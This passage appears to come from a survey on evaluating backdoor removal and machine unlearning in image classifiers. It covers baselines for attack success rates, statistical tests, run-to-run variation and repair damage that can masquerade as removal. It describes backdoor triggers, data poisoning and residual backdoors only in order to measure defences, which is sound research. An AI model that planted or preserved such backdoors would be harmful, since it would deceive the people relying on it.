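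In *Class-wise Federated Unlearning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added triggers to one client's images of one class and changed their labels to a different class, the target. They then measured how often the model gave those images the target label, so the count included no images that really belonged to the target class. One of their datasets was CelebA, a set of face photographs, which they sorted into four classes by whether the person was male and whether their mouth was slightly open.

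| Experiment | Dataset (classes) | Chance rate | ASR of the retrained model | Are target-class inputs counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balordi and colleagues | MNIST (10) | 10% | 0.11% | No, judging by the score |
| Li and colleagues | MNIST (10) | 10% | 0.01–0.37% | No |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (10) | 10% | 0.01–1.63% | No |
| Li and colleagues | CelebA (4) | 25% | 0.39–1.33% | No |
| Han and colleagues | MNIST (10) | 10% | 9.02–9.03% | Probably |
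| Han and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST (10) | 10% | 10.21–10.24% | Probably |
| Han and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (10) | 10% | 10.42–13.07% | Probably |
| Jin and colleagues | DomainNet (10) | 10% | 8.86% | Unclear |
| Jin and colleagues | ImageNet sample (20) | 5% | 5.46% | Probably |
| Jin and colleagues | Flowers (5) | 20% | 12.45% | Unclear |

The retrained models score close to the chance rate mainly where the test probably included the target class. Where it didn't, they often score below 2%. On CelebA, a repaired model with an ASR of 20% would look better than random guessing, even though clean models score about 1%.

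A score near the chance rate from a retrained model doesn't prove that the tester counted images from the target class, though. Jin et al. and Han et al. both trained fairly weak CIFAR-10 networks, about 64–65% accurate, and their retrained models scored 12.32% and 10.42–13.07% respectively. Han et al.'s scores probably come mostly from real members of the target class, but Jin et al.'s may come entirely from mistakes. The Flowers result fits neither way of counting well, since a 97%-accurate model with evenly spread mistakes would score under 1% without the target class and about 20% with it.

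The same ambiguity affects Halimi and colleagues' MNIST result, an ASR of 11.38% after unlearning and one further round of training. They excluded images of the target digit, "9", when they inserted the trigger, but they may have done so only in the training data. If the test included real 9s, a clean model would score about 10%, and the backdoor was nearly gone. If it didn't, the experiment by Balordi and colleagues, which used the same target digit and a patch of the same size, suggests a baseline near 0.1%, and the backdoor still worked on about 11% of triggered digits. The test probably did include 9s, because Halimi and colleagues found that fully retrained models had similar success rates to their unlearned ones.

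A retrained model is a fair reference only if its training has finished. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, retraining took 30 to 40 rounds to bring ASR down to 9%, so stopping early would have raised the baseline and made any unlearning method look better. Fully retrained models also vary, so one may be a poor estimate of how clean models behave. When Jin and colleagues divided MNIST among the clients in three ways, their retrained models had ASRs of 1.92%, 9.94% and 1.49%.

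### Choosing a reference

Many papers implicitly use zero as the reference by treating a lower ASR as always better. Han and colleagues took a score of 0.0% as confirmation that their model disregarded the poisoned inputs, even though their retrained models scored 9% or more. Zero is close to the score of a model without the backdoor when the target class is excluded and the classifier is accurate. For the retrained models of Li and colleagues, zero is off by at most 1.63 points, while the chance rate is off by 8 to 25. But with zero as the reference, a method looks better when it pushes ASR below the level of a clean model, which is usually a sign of damage.

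Which method ranks best can depend on whether its ASR is compared with the chance rate or with a retrained model's ASR. Jin and colleagues compared their own method with eight others. On MNIST, the FedEraser method came closest to the 10% chance rate, with an ASR of 9.33%, but their own method's 7.22% was closer to the retrained model's 3.12%. On FashionMNIST, FedEraser again came closest to 10%, with 11.07%, but it ranked only sixth of the nine methods in closeness to the retrained model. The Flipping method ranked first, with 4.70% against the retrained model's 4.62%.

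A tester can also use the repaired model as its own reference, by running it on the same images without the trigger. Let $u$ be the share of images from other classes that it labels as the target in that case. Then $\text{ASR}-u$ measures how much the trigger still raises the target rate. This comparison is cheap, and it accounts for classes that the model confuses anyway. But it attributes the trigger's ordinary effects to the backdoor:

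$$\text{ASR}-u=(\text{ASR}-e)+(e-u).$$

Suppose a repaired model labels 0.6% of ordinary images and 5% of triggered images "airplane", and a clean model labels 3% of the same triggered images "airplane". The trigger raises the repaired model's rate by 4.4 points, but only 2 of those points are above the clean model's rate on triggered images. The other 2.4 are the difference between the clean model's 3% on triggered images and the repaired model's 0.6% on ordinary ones.

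This method can also miss damage. If a repair makes the model label many ordinary images "airplane", both rates rise, so the difference between them doesn't show the damage.

When resources allow, the best reference is a set of clean models run on the same triggered inputs under the same counting rule. It also helps to apply the unlearning method to a clean model, as Abad and colleagues recommend. In their runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 networks, the average ASR for each of 13 defences was between 0.0% and 0.8%, below the chance rate of 1%. The 0.0% came from AIBD, which nearly destroyed the model's accuracy, so it isn't evidence of a good defence. Several defences that kept accuracy above 70% scored 0.6–0.7%, somewhat higher than if the models' mistakes were spread evenly across classes. But with 100 classes, the chance rate and the clean rate are both within one percentage point of zero,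 so a residual ASR of 20% is far too high by any of these references.

### Excess and normalised attack success

Excess ASR is the residual ASR minus the baseline $b$ that fits the same test set and counting rule:

$$\text{excess ASR}=\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}-b .$$

Subtracting the baseline largely removes the difference between the two counting rules. In the previous section's example, the unlearned CIFAR-10 model labelled 930 real airplanes and 90 other images as "airplane", so its ASR is 1% if real airplanes are excluded and 10.2% if they are included. If a clean model would have labelled 950 real airplanes and 50 other images that way, the baselines are 0.56% and 10%, and excess ASR is 0.44 points with real airplanes excluded and 0.2 points with them included.

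The remaining gap arises because the repaired model mislabels 40 more images as airplanes but also misses 20 more real airplanes. These errors partly cancel when images of all classes are counted, which is another reason to exclude the target class.

Excess ASR doesn't take account of how well the attack worked originally. The normalised form does:

$$\text{normalised ASR}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}-b}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-b}.$$

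The ratio $(\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}-b)/(\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-b)$, where $b$ is a clean model's score, is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if the model now scores the same as a clean one. If the backdoor fires on a share $f$ of inputs and the model otherwise behaves like a clean one, then $\text{ASR}-b=f(1-b)$. The factor $1-b$ cancels in the ratio, leaving $f_{\text{after}}/f_{\text{before}}$, the fraction of the backdoor's original activity that remains.

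Balordi and colleagues use a mirror image of this formula for data deletion. Their normalised forgetting score divides the drop in accuracy on the deleted data by the drop that retraining would produce, so 1 means complete forgetting. In one CIFAR-10 test, accuracy on the deleted client's data fell from 69.47% to 10.51%, while the retrained model's accuracy was 0%, so the forgetting score was 0.85. They did not apply the formula to ASR, but their MNIST result would have scored 0.90, meaning that about a tenth of the attack's excess success remained even though the ASR had reached their goal of 10%.

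A wrong baseline also distorts normalised ASR. In one of the CelebA tests by Li and colleagues, a pruning method reduced ASR from 62.13% to 36.43%, and the retrained model scored 0.63%. Normalised ASR is 58% with the retrained model's score as the baseline, so more than half of the backdoor's activity survived. It would be 31% with the 25% chance rate as the baseline.

Normalising matters most when attacks differ in strength. The method of Jin and colleagues left similar excess ASRs on MNIST (4.1 points) and CIFAR-10 (5.5 points). But in a separate comparison of training methods, ASR before unlearning was 93.73% on MNIST and 54.80% on CIFAR-10. If those rates also held in the main experiments, about 5% of the backdoor's effect remained on MNIST and 13% on CIFAR-10.

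Normalised ASR becomes unreliable when the attack barely worked before unlearning. If ASR was 2% before unlearning and 1.5% after, and the baseline is 1%, the normalised ASR is 50%, but a different result on a few images could change that figure a lot. Papers should therefore also give the original, residual and baseline rates. A negative value means the repaired model scores below the baseline, which is usually a reason to check the model for damage.

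### When no clean model can be trained

A defender who has only a suspicious downloaded model usually can't train a clean one. Abad and colleagues raise the same objection to defences that rely on auxiliary models, which often have to be trained from scratch.

The defender may instead be able to use a model from an unrelated source that performs the same task with similar accuracy. That model is unlikely to contain the same backdoor, and the defender can run it on the same triggered inputs. The defender can also train a smaller model on trusted data, but it will probably be less accurate. Its natural target rate may therefore be too high, so a repaired model that scores just below that rate hasn't clearly been shown to be free of the backdoor.

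If no other model is available, the defender can test the repaired model without the trigger, as described above, and then with control patterns. If the trigger is a coloured square, the controls might be squares of the same size in the same corner, but with other colours or random pixels. These hide the same part of the picture, so if the real trigger produces many more "airplane" labels, hiding that corner can't explain the difference. The trigger might still work as an adversarial pattern, causing those labels even without a backdoor, and only a clean model can rule this out. Control patterns can also set the baseline too high, because a backdoor may respond to patterns that resemble its trigger.

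The model's other mistakes provide another check. In the MNIST experiment by Balordi and colleagues, the unlearned model labelled 10.14% of triggered digits "9". It gave each of the other eight wrong labels to roughly 4% of them on average, so "9" was about two and a half times as common. General confusion could account for about 4 of the 10 percentage points, and the rest is suspicious. The excess doesn't prove that the backdoor survived, because handwritten 4s and 7s can look like 9s. The defender would need to check whether "9" is just as common a mistake without the trigger.

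## Deciding whether the remaining attack success is above the baseline

Even a perfectly repaired model is unlikely to have exactly the same measured attack success rate as a clean reference model. The test set is limited, so two equally good models will usually differ on a few images. Training is also partly random, so two models trained in the same way can have different true rates. A larger test set reduces the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

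### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a tester adds the trigger to the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images that aren't airplanes and runs two models on them. The clean reference model labels 50 of them "airplane", which is the natural target rate of 0.56% derived in the previous section. The repaired model labels 108 of them "airplane", a residual ASR of 1.2%.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, meaning the rate on an unlimited supply of similar images. The method behind it produces ranges that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The simplest textbook interval is unreliable for rates near zero, and Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, suggest the Wilson interval for such cases. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ images, with $z=1.96$, it is

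$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

The difference between the two models needs its own interval. If $\hat p_u$ is the repaired model's rate and $\hat p_c$ the clean model's, an approximate one is

$$\hat p_u-\hat p_c\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_u(1-\hat p_u)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_c(1-\hat p_c)}{n}} .$$

| | Labelled "airplane" | Rate | 95% interval |
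|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference model | 50 of 9,000 | 0.56% | 0.42% to 0.73% |
| Repaired model | 108 of 9,000 | 1.20% | 0.99% to 1.45% |
| Difference (excess ASR) | 58 | 0.64 points | 0.37 to 0.92 points |

The interval for the difference lies entirely above zero, so the repaired model's attack success rate is above the baseline. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap this large would appear in about four tests in a million. Most papers would still consider a rate of 1.2% clean. Li and colleagues, for example, call their method's backdoor removal satisfying at average attack success rates of 1.20–2.81% on CIFAR-10.

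The excess is also small. If the original ASR was 95%, the normalised ASR is now 0.7%, so the repair removed more than 99% of the backdoor's activity. Whether the remainder matters is a separate question from whether it exists, and it depends on what an attacker could do with it. (The excess might also come from damage to the model, which these counts can't distinguish from a surviving backdoor.)

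### Comparing the same images

Both models were tested on the same 9,000 images, some of which either model could easily mistake for airplanes. The calculation above treats the two sets of results as if they came from different images. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by counting only the images that exactly one model classifies as airplanes.

Suppose the counts break down like this:

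| | Clean model: "airplane" | Clean model: another label |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired model: "airplane" | 35 | 73 |
| Repaired model: another label | 15 | 8,877 |

Let $b$ be the 73 images that only the repaired model calls airplanes, and $c$ the 15 that only the clean model does. The interval is now

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\ \pm\ \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} ,$$

or 0.44 to 0.85 points, about a quarter narrower than before.

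Pairing can change the verdict in a closer case. If the repaired model had labelled only 65 images "airplane", the excess would be 0.17 points, and the unpaired interval would run from −0.07 to 0.40, which includes zero. But suppose the clean model also labelled 45 of those images "airplane", plus 5 that the repaired model did not. The models would then disagree on 25 images, split 20 to 5, and the paired interval would run from 0.06 to 0.28 points, which excludes zero. By McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, a split at least this uneven would occur 0.4% of the time if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way.

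The previous section's comparison of the repaired model with and without the trigger is also paired, because it tests each image both ways. Researchers rely on this comparison when they use backdoors as watermarks to prove that someone trained a model on their dataset. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022) takes 100 images from outside the target class and measures how much the trigger raises the model's probability for the target class. On image datasets, the average rise was 0.72–0.99 for models trained on the marked data. It was close to zero for clean models and for marked models tested with the wrong trigger.

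Probabilities are more informative than labels because a trigger can raise the target's probability from 1% to 30% without changing the predicted label. In the same experiments on images, the test gave p-values of $10^{-23}$ or smaller for marked models when it used probabilities, but as high as 0.018 when it used only labels. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. The probability version uses a paired t-test. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023) uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works with the ranks of the differences and so doesn't need them to follow a normal distribution. The Wilcoxon test is probably safer after unlearning, when the trigger may barely change the target's probability on most images but change it a lot on a few.

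### When the test finds no difference

Suppose the tester had used only 500 images, and the repaired model labelled 6 of them "airplane" against the clean model's 3. These rates, 1.2% and 0.6%, are almost the same as in the worked example. An interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals because the counts are small, runs from about −0.7 to 2.0 points. Because the interval includes zero, a careless paper would report "no significant difference from a clean model", even though the interval also includes an excess of 2 points, three times the excess established by the larger test.

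A small enough test will nearly always find no difference. A tester needs about 3,300 images for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true attack success rates of 0.56% and 1.2%, using an unpaired test at the usual 5% significance level.

Finding no successes at all has the same limitation. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

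$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n} .$$

For 0 successes out of 256, this is about 1.2%. Zero successes on 256 images is therefore barely enough to rule out the residual ASR in the worked example. It also provides little evidence about whether the model matches a clean one, since a clean model with a natural target rate of 0.56% would score zero on 24% of such tests.

The watermark test was designed to detect backdoors and can mislead when used to certify their removal. It requires the trigger to raise the target's probability by more than a set margin (0.2 in the experiments), which protects innocent people from accusations based on tiny effects. The paper derives a condition under which the test will detect a backdoor. With 100 images, a 5% significance level and a target probability below 1% on clean images, that condition requires the backdoor to work on at least about 29% of images.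 A repaired model could therefore keep a backdoor that works on a fifth of images and still produce no significant result.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest acceptable excess ASR, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. Testers usually compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declare the models equivalent if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. (This gives a 5% error rate because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, each at 5%.) A test on too few inputs now counts against the unlearning method, because the interval is too wide to fit within the margin.

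With a margin of 0.5 points, the repaired model in the worked example fails because its paired 90% interval, 0.47 to 0.82 points, extends above the margin. The model with 65 "airplane" labels passes, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.26 points. Its attack success is still detectably above the baseline, but the excess is smaller than the margin the tester chose.

An ASR well below the clean model's is usually a sign of damage, so the lower limit matters too. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging unlearning in language models against an explicit reference model, treats a difference in either direction as a failure. A capability that the reference lacks indicates remaining influence, and unlearning should not suppress a capability that the reference has.

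The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterward they can always find one that the interval fits. The margin should depend on how the model will be used. An excess of 0.5 points might be tolerable in a photo-sorting app but not in a malware filter, where an attacker can submit thousands of files. Smaller margins require more images. Again without pairing, the tester needs about 2,700 images per model for an 80% chance of showing that a model with a true excess of zero is less than 0.5 points above the baseline. A margin of 0.1 points requires 25 times as many, which is more than CIFAR-10 contains.

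### The Athena test

Sommer and colleagues' method for checking data deletion, described earlier, specifies both kinds of error in advance. The published version, *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022), compares two hypotheses. Under $H_0$ the company has deleted the user's data, and under $H_1$ it hasn't. The error rate $\alpha$ is the chance of accusing an honest company, and $\beta$ is the chance of clearing a dishonest one.

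Let $q$ be the backdoor's success rate if the company deleted the data and $p$ the rate if it didn't. The user can estimate $p$ by querying the model before asking for deletion, and $q$ by trying a new trigger that the model has never seen. The user then sends $n$ triggered inputs and counts the successes. If each query succeeds independently, the count follows a binomial distribution. The user picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which an honest company would exceed it with probability at most $\alpha$, and makes an accusation if the count is above $t$. The chance of missing a dishonest company is then

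$$\beta=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} .$$

On CIFAR-10, $q$ was 7.75% and $p$ was 95.67%. With 30 queries and $\alpha = 10^{-3}$, the threshold is 8, so nine successes are enough for an accusation, and $\beta$ is about $4\times10^{-24}$.

Thirty queries are plenty because the two rates are far apart. But when Sommer and colleagues removed 70% of the poisoned samples before training, $p$ fell to 25.15% while $q$ was 9.41%, and 30 queries failed to detect the undeleted data about 80% of the time. By the usual normal approximation, reducing both error rates to one in a thousand would take about 200 queries in that case. Distinguishing 1.2% from 0.56% with the same reliability would take roughly 7,700.

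The test is a poor guide to whether unlearning has fully removed a backdoor, because its alternative hypothesis is a backdoor at its original strength and unlearning usually leaves a much weaker one. With the CIFAR-10 threshold, a backdoor that still succeeded 15% of the time, about twice the rate for deleted data, would go undetected in 97% of tests. A tester could adapt the method by setting $p$ to the smallest success rate worth detecting and increasing the number of queries accordingly.

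The formula also assumes that every user's backdoor works at the average rate, but this was false. A few users' backdoors had high success rates even though the model had never seen their data, probably because other users had chosen similar triggers with the same target label. Once the researchers allowed for such differences, the chance that a single CIFAR-10 user would miss a dishonest company rose from $4\times10^{-24}$ to 3.8%. Pooling two users' results reduced it to 0.1%, and pooling three users' results reduced it to less than one in 100,000. More queries by the same user would not have fixed the problem, because they would all have tested the same unusual trigger.

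### Variation between training runs

Trained models vary, as users' triggers do. The intervals in the worked example are for one repaired model and one clean model, and they would shrink towards zero width with enough images. Even then, another clean model trained from different random weights might have a natural target rate of 0.3% or 1.3%.

A tester deciding whether to deploy one particular repaired model needs several clean reference models, to see how much clean models vary. If the repaired model scores above all of them, that is only some evidence that the backdoor remains, because a clean model could also score highest by chance. Another clean model would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would score above five reference models one time in six. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 reference models, unless the tester assumes a shape for the distribution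 of clean models' scores.

Someone who wants to know whether an unlearning method works in general also needs several backdoored models, each trained separately, and ideally several unlearning runs on each. Many papers instead start every unlearning run from the same trained model. Lanyon and colleagues tested this practice on image classifiers by training 75 models for each task and running each unlearning method ten times on every model. With $I$ trained models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

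$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right) ,$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to training and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance due to unlearning. Increasing $J$ shrinks only the second term.

Their experiments removed whole classes and measured accuracy on the class that the model should have forgotten. For the method UNSIR, the variance averaged 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs from the same model (in squared percentage points). Ten unlearning runs from one trained model would therefore give an average with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, while one run from each of ten trained models would reduce that to 2.5. Another method, SSD, always produces the same result from the same starting model, but its results had a standard deviation of about 21 points across different starting models. Some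 methods varied much less, and Random Labels hardly varied at all on this measure, so a small pilot study is a sensible way to decide how many runs to do.

Backdoor defences show similar instability. In the repeated trials by Abad and colleagues described earlier, ASR was less stable than clean accuracy, even in a very standard setting with a BadNets patch on 0.5% of CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 network. Stable accuracy therefore does not imply stable removal. The researchers recommend reporting the average with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation, the interquartile range or the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient of variation is poorly suited to successful repairs, because dividing by a mean near zero exaggerates trivial fluctuations. With only ten runs, a paper could report all ten results.

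Longer unlearning runs may need to be repeated more times. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its experiments on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with four random seeds. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then steadily widened.

Repeated runs can show that a lower score is not actually better. Li and colleagues ran ten trials for each class of triggered images and compared their method, FedAF, with retraining. Two of their CIFAR-10 results are below. The intervals for the difference were calculated by treating the published spreads as standard deviations.

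| Triggered images | FedAF | Retrained | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 (airplanes) | 1.45 ± 1.02% | 0.01 ± 0.00% | 1.44 points (0.71 to 2.17) |
| Class 3 (cats) | 1.76 ± 0.83% | 1.59 ± 1.25% | 0.17 points (−0.84 to 1.18) |

FedAF's ASR is lower on airplanes than on cats, but it is clearly above the baseline only on airplanes. On cats, the data aren't enough to tell whether FedAF differs from retraining, or to show that it matches retraining to within half a point. Li and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they compared removes the backdoor as completely as retraining. The airplane result fits that conclusion, but the cat result isn't enough to support it.

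### Averages over attacks

Papers often test a defence against several attacks and report the average success rate. Suppose a method brings four attacks down to the natural target rate of 0.56% but leaves a fifth at 6%. The fifth backdoor, which an attacker would choose, still works at more than ten times the natural target rate, but the average of 1.65% makes the defence look successful.

Averaging over attacks can also make a defence look mediocre when it is excellent against some attacks and useless against others. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that two defences, NAD and PDB, reduced ASR to 1% or less for simple triggers added to the image. Averaged over all the attacks and network designs, the ASR that remained after these defences was between 20% and 37%, depending on the poisoning rate. They single out Narcissus, the clean-label attack, as one that evades defences that inspect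 pixels or weights. A paper that tested NAD and PDB only on simple triggers could truthfully report near-total removal.

Each attack therefore needs its own residual ASR, baseline and interval. However, running more tests produces more false alarms. If a tester checks 20 triggers at the 5% level and the results are independent, a clean model will fail at least one check 64% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of triggers and test each at 0.25%. This requires more images per trigger.

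## When attack success falls because the model is damaged

Attack success also falls when a repair damages the model. A network that can no longer recognise airplanes won't label a triggered dog "airplane", so its attack success rate (ASR) is zero whether or not the trigger still affects it. Clean accuracy and recovery accuracy reveal much of this damage, but some appears only in per-class accuracy.

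### What each kind of damage looks like

The table describes four hypothetical CIFAR-10 networks, with "airplane" as the target class. ASR and recovery accuracy exclude images of real airplanes. Target-class accuracy is the share of airplane images without the trigger that the network labels correctly.

| Network | ASR | Clean accuracy | Target-class accuracy | Recovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
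| Never poisoned | 0.56% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Never answers "airplane" | 0% | 85.5% | 0% | 95% |
| Labels every triggered image "cat" | 0% | 95% | 95% | 11.1% |
| Labels every image "cat" | 0% | 10% | 0% | 11.1% |

All three damaged networks have a lower ASR than the clean one. Target-class accuracy is the most direct check for a network that never predicts "airplane". The network's recovery accuracy looks normal because that measure excludes airplanes, and its clean accuracy falls by only 9.5 points. With 100 classes, clean accuracy would fall by about one point.

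The network that labels every triggered image "cat" still responds to the trigger every time. *BackdoorBench* describes the defender's aim as an equal fall in ASR and rise in recovery accuracy, so comparing the two changes is a quick test for this problem. If ASR drops from 95% to 1% but recovery accuracy rises only from 5% to 60%, the share of triggered images given some other wrong label has grown by 39 points.

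Some damage would not show up in any of the four measurements. Suppose a defender fine-tunes the network on triggered images from the other nine classes, with correct labels. No airplane in that training set has the square, so the network could learn that the square is evidence against "airplane". It might then recognise ordinary airplanes but miss those with the square. To check for this, the tester has to add the square to airplane images and compare the network's accuracy on them with a clean reference model's.

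### Unlearning the target class along with the trigger

Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* that their method could make a network forget the whole target class. The method passes triggered images through the backdoored network and averages the activations in its later layers. It then reverses the sign of these averages, rescales them to have a mean of 1, and multiplies the weights by the result. This edit needs no training and only a handful of images.

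On a CIFAR-10 network with "bird" as the target, the edit reduced ASR from 94.5% to 0% and clean accuracy from 70.5% to 65.5%. Accuracy on real birds was also 0%. This is unsurprising, because a backdoor gives triggered images internal features that lead to the target class, and the network probably needs many of the same features to recognise real birds. Overall accuracy fell by only five points because birds were a tenth of the test set. Accuracy on the other nine classes averaged 72.8%, slightly better than the 71.4% of a network retrained without the poison, presumably because the edited network no longer misclassified any of them as birds.

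The retrained network had an ASR of 4.0% and recognised 60.6% of real birds. The edited network's ASR was therefore about four points below the natural target rate, which is a warning sign. If an imperfect classifier no longer mistakes any triggered frogs or airplanes for birds, it may have become less likely to predict "bird" for any image, including those of real birds. A general improvement in accuracy could also lower the ASR, but here clean accuracy fell.

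An ASR below the natural target rate is a less useful warning of damage when the classifier is very accurate. If the natural rate is 0.1%, ASR can't fall far below it, so a model that has lost the target class has almost the same ASR as a clean one. Detecting the loss then requires measuring target-class accuracy directly, which is why Yu treats it as a primary metric.

Hsieh and colleagues added an optional repair step, which briefly fine-tunes the edited network on clean images and then on triggered ones. It worked well on MNIST, where accuracy on the target digit rose from 0% to 96.1% and ASR was 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, bird accuracy recovered to 42.1%, but ASR rose to 9.8% and clean accuracy fell further, to 59.9%. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, the repair left accuracy at 10% and ASR at 0%, the same scores as a network that always outputs one non-target label.

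The repair step can also bring the backdoor back. In a version of the experiment where the defender didn't know the trigger, the edit reduced both a VGG16 network's ASR and its accuracy on birds to 0%. Fine-tuning on clean images then raised bird accuracy to 57.8% and ASR to 92.2%. ASR had evidently fallen to 0% because the network had lost the bird class.

### A collapsed model can also have a high score

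A network that gives every image the same label has an ASR of either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that label is the target. This probably explains some odd results that Abad and colleagues got when they applied defences to ImageNet networks trained without poisoned data. Without a defence, these networks averaged 58% to 82% accuracy, depending on the design.

| Defence | Average accuracy | Average ASR |
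|---|---|---|
| NAD | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Reback | 0.1% | 62.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.1% | 0.0% |

None of these networks had a backdoor. Each one probably collapsed to a single output, though this is an inference from the averages. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network that always predicts the same class is right 0.1% of the time. If half of the NAD runs collapsed to the target label and half to other labels, the average ASR would be 50%, even though each run would score either 100% or 0%.

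The other averages fit this explanation, since a handful of runs that each scored 0% or 100% would average to a fraction with a small denominator. Reback's 62.5% is five eighths. At some of the higher poisoning rates, NAD averaged 42.9% (three sevenths) and Reback 57.1% (four sevenths).

It is less clear why so many networks would end up predicting the target, since it is only one of 1,000 labels. One guess is a numerical failure. If all of a network's outputs become invalid numbers, common software returns the first class, and researchers often choose that class as the target.

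NAD and Spectral Signatures both left the networks useless, as the accuracy figures show. A tester who measured only ASR might conclude instead that NAD had put backdoors into clean networks and that Spectral Signatures had worked perfectly.

### Losses that overall accuracy hides

A repair can do serious damage to a few classes without much effect on overall accuracy, and those classes needn't include the target. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measure this damage by comparing each class's accuracy before and after repair. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on ordinary images of class $c$, its preservation loss is

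$$D_c=\max(0,\ A_c^{\text{before}}-A_c^{\text{after}}) .$$

A class that improves has a loss of zero. The change in overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one class because it averages over all classes. With 100 equally common classes, a 30-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. If another class also gains 30 points, overall accuracy doesn't change.

A list of 100 losses is hard to compare across experiments, so they use two summaries. Worst-class preservation loss is the largest $D_c$. Tail preservation loss is the average over the worst-affected 20% of classes, which is two classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. A repair that causes a 30-point loss in one class has the same worst-class loss as one that causes a 30-point loss in each of ten classes, but the second has a much larger tail loss.

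They tested six repair methods against three attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German road signs in 43 classes. Each method produced several candidate models, for example at different stages of fine-tuning. The researchers chose the candidate with the highest overall accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%. They looked at individual classes only afterwards, so the models below are the ones that ordinary evaluation would favour. Each row averages the one to three repetitions that met the ASR limit.

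| Dataset and attack | Repair method | ASR | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Tail loss (points) | Worst-class loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | Fine-pruning | 2.23% | 0.00 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.4 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | Fine-tuning | 8.99% | +1.98 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
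| GTSRB, Input-Aware | Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.6 | 25.2 |

D3 scored very well on the usual measures but sharply reduced accuracy on some classes. It pushes the network's weights away from their backdoored starting point, and here it nearly eliminated an attack that computes a different trigger for each image, while overall accuracy rose slightly. In every repetition, however, one class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy. The 20 worst-affected classes lost 11 points on average, so for overall accuracy to rise, the other 80 must have gained nearly four points on average.

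The target class lost only one point, so it was not the source of the damage. In 36 of the 48 reported combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target was never the worst-affected class. The main exception was ANP on CIFAR-100, where the target class lost 52 points although overall accuracy fell by less than two. A tester therefore needs to check accuracy in every class, including the target. A fixed list of vulnerable classes is not reliable, because different repair methods usually damaged different classes.

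The pattern also appeared with other target classes, other network designs and clean-label attacks. It persisted when every class had equal weight in the overall average. On GTSRB, where some signs are much more common than others, that average held steady or rose in 14 of 16 cases, yet all 16 had some tail loss.

Some of these losses are probably noise, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair has no real effect on any class, but 10% of the images switch between being classified correctly and incorrectly, half in each direction. The change in each class's accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The worst of 100 classes would typically lose about 8 points, and the worst 20 would lose about 4.4 on average. The fine-tuning result against WaNet is similar to this. The D3 losses look too large to be this kind of noise, because even if 40%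 of images switched, the worst class would typically lose only about 16 points.

Song and colleagues also used a single backdoored model for each combination of dataset, attack and network design. Because training runs vary, part of the apparent loss could be a return to normal in classes where that model happened to do unusually well. Comparing several clean models class by class would show how large a difference to expect without damage.

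### Where the accuracy comparison starts

Most papers also measure how much accuracy a repaired model has lost by comparing it with the backdoored model. If the backdoored model was badly trained, a repair can appear to improve it. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, traced several such improvements to a configuration setting in *BackdoorBench*.

Training usually ends with smaller and smaller changes to the weights, which improves accuracy. For three of the benchmark's attacks (WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP), the first reduction in the size of these changes was due at epoch 100, when training stopped, so it never happened. Fine-tuning these networks then improved them in a way unrelated to the backdoor.

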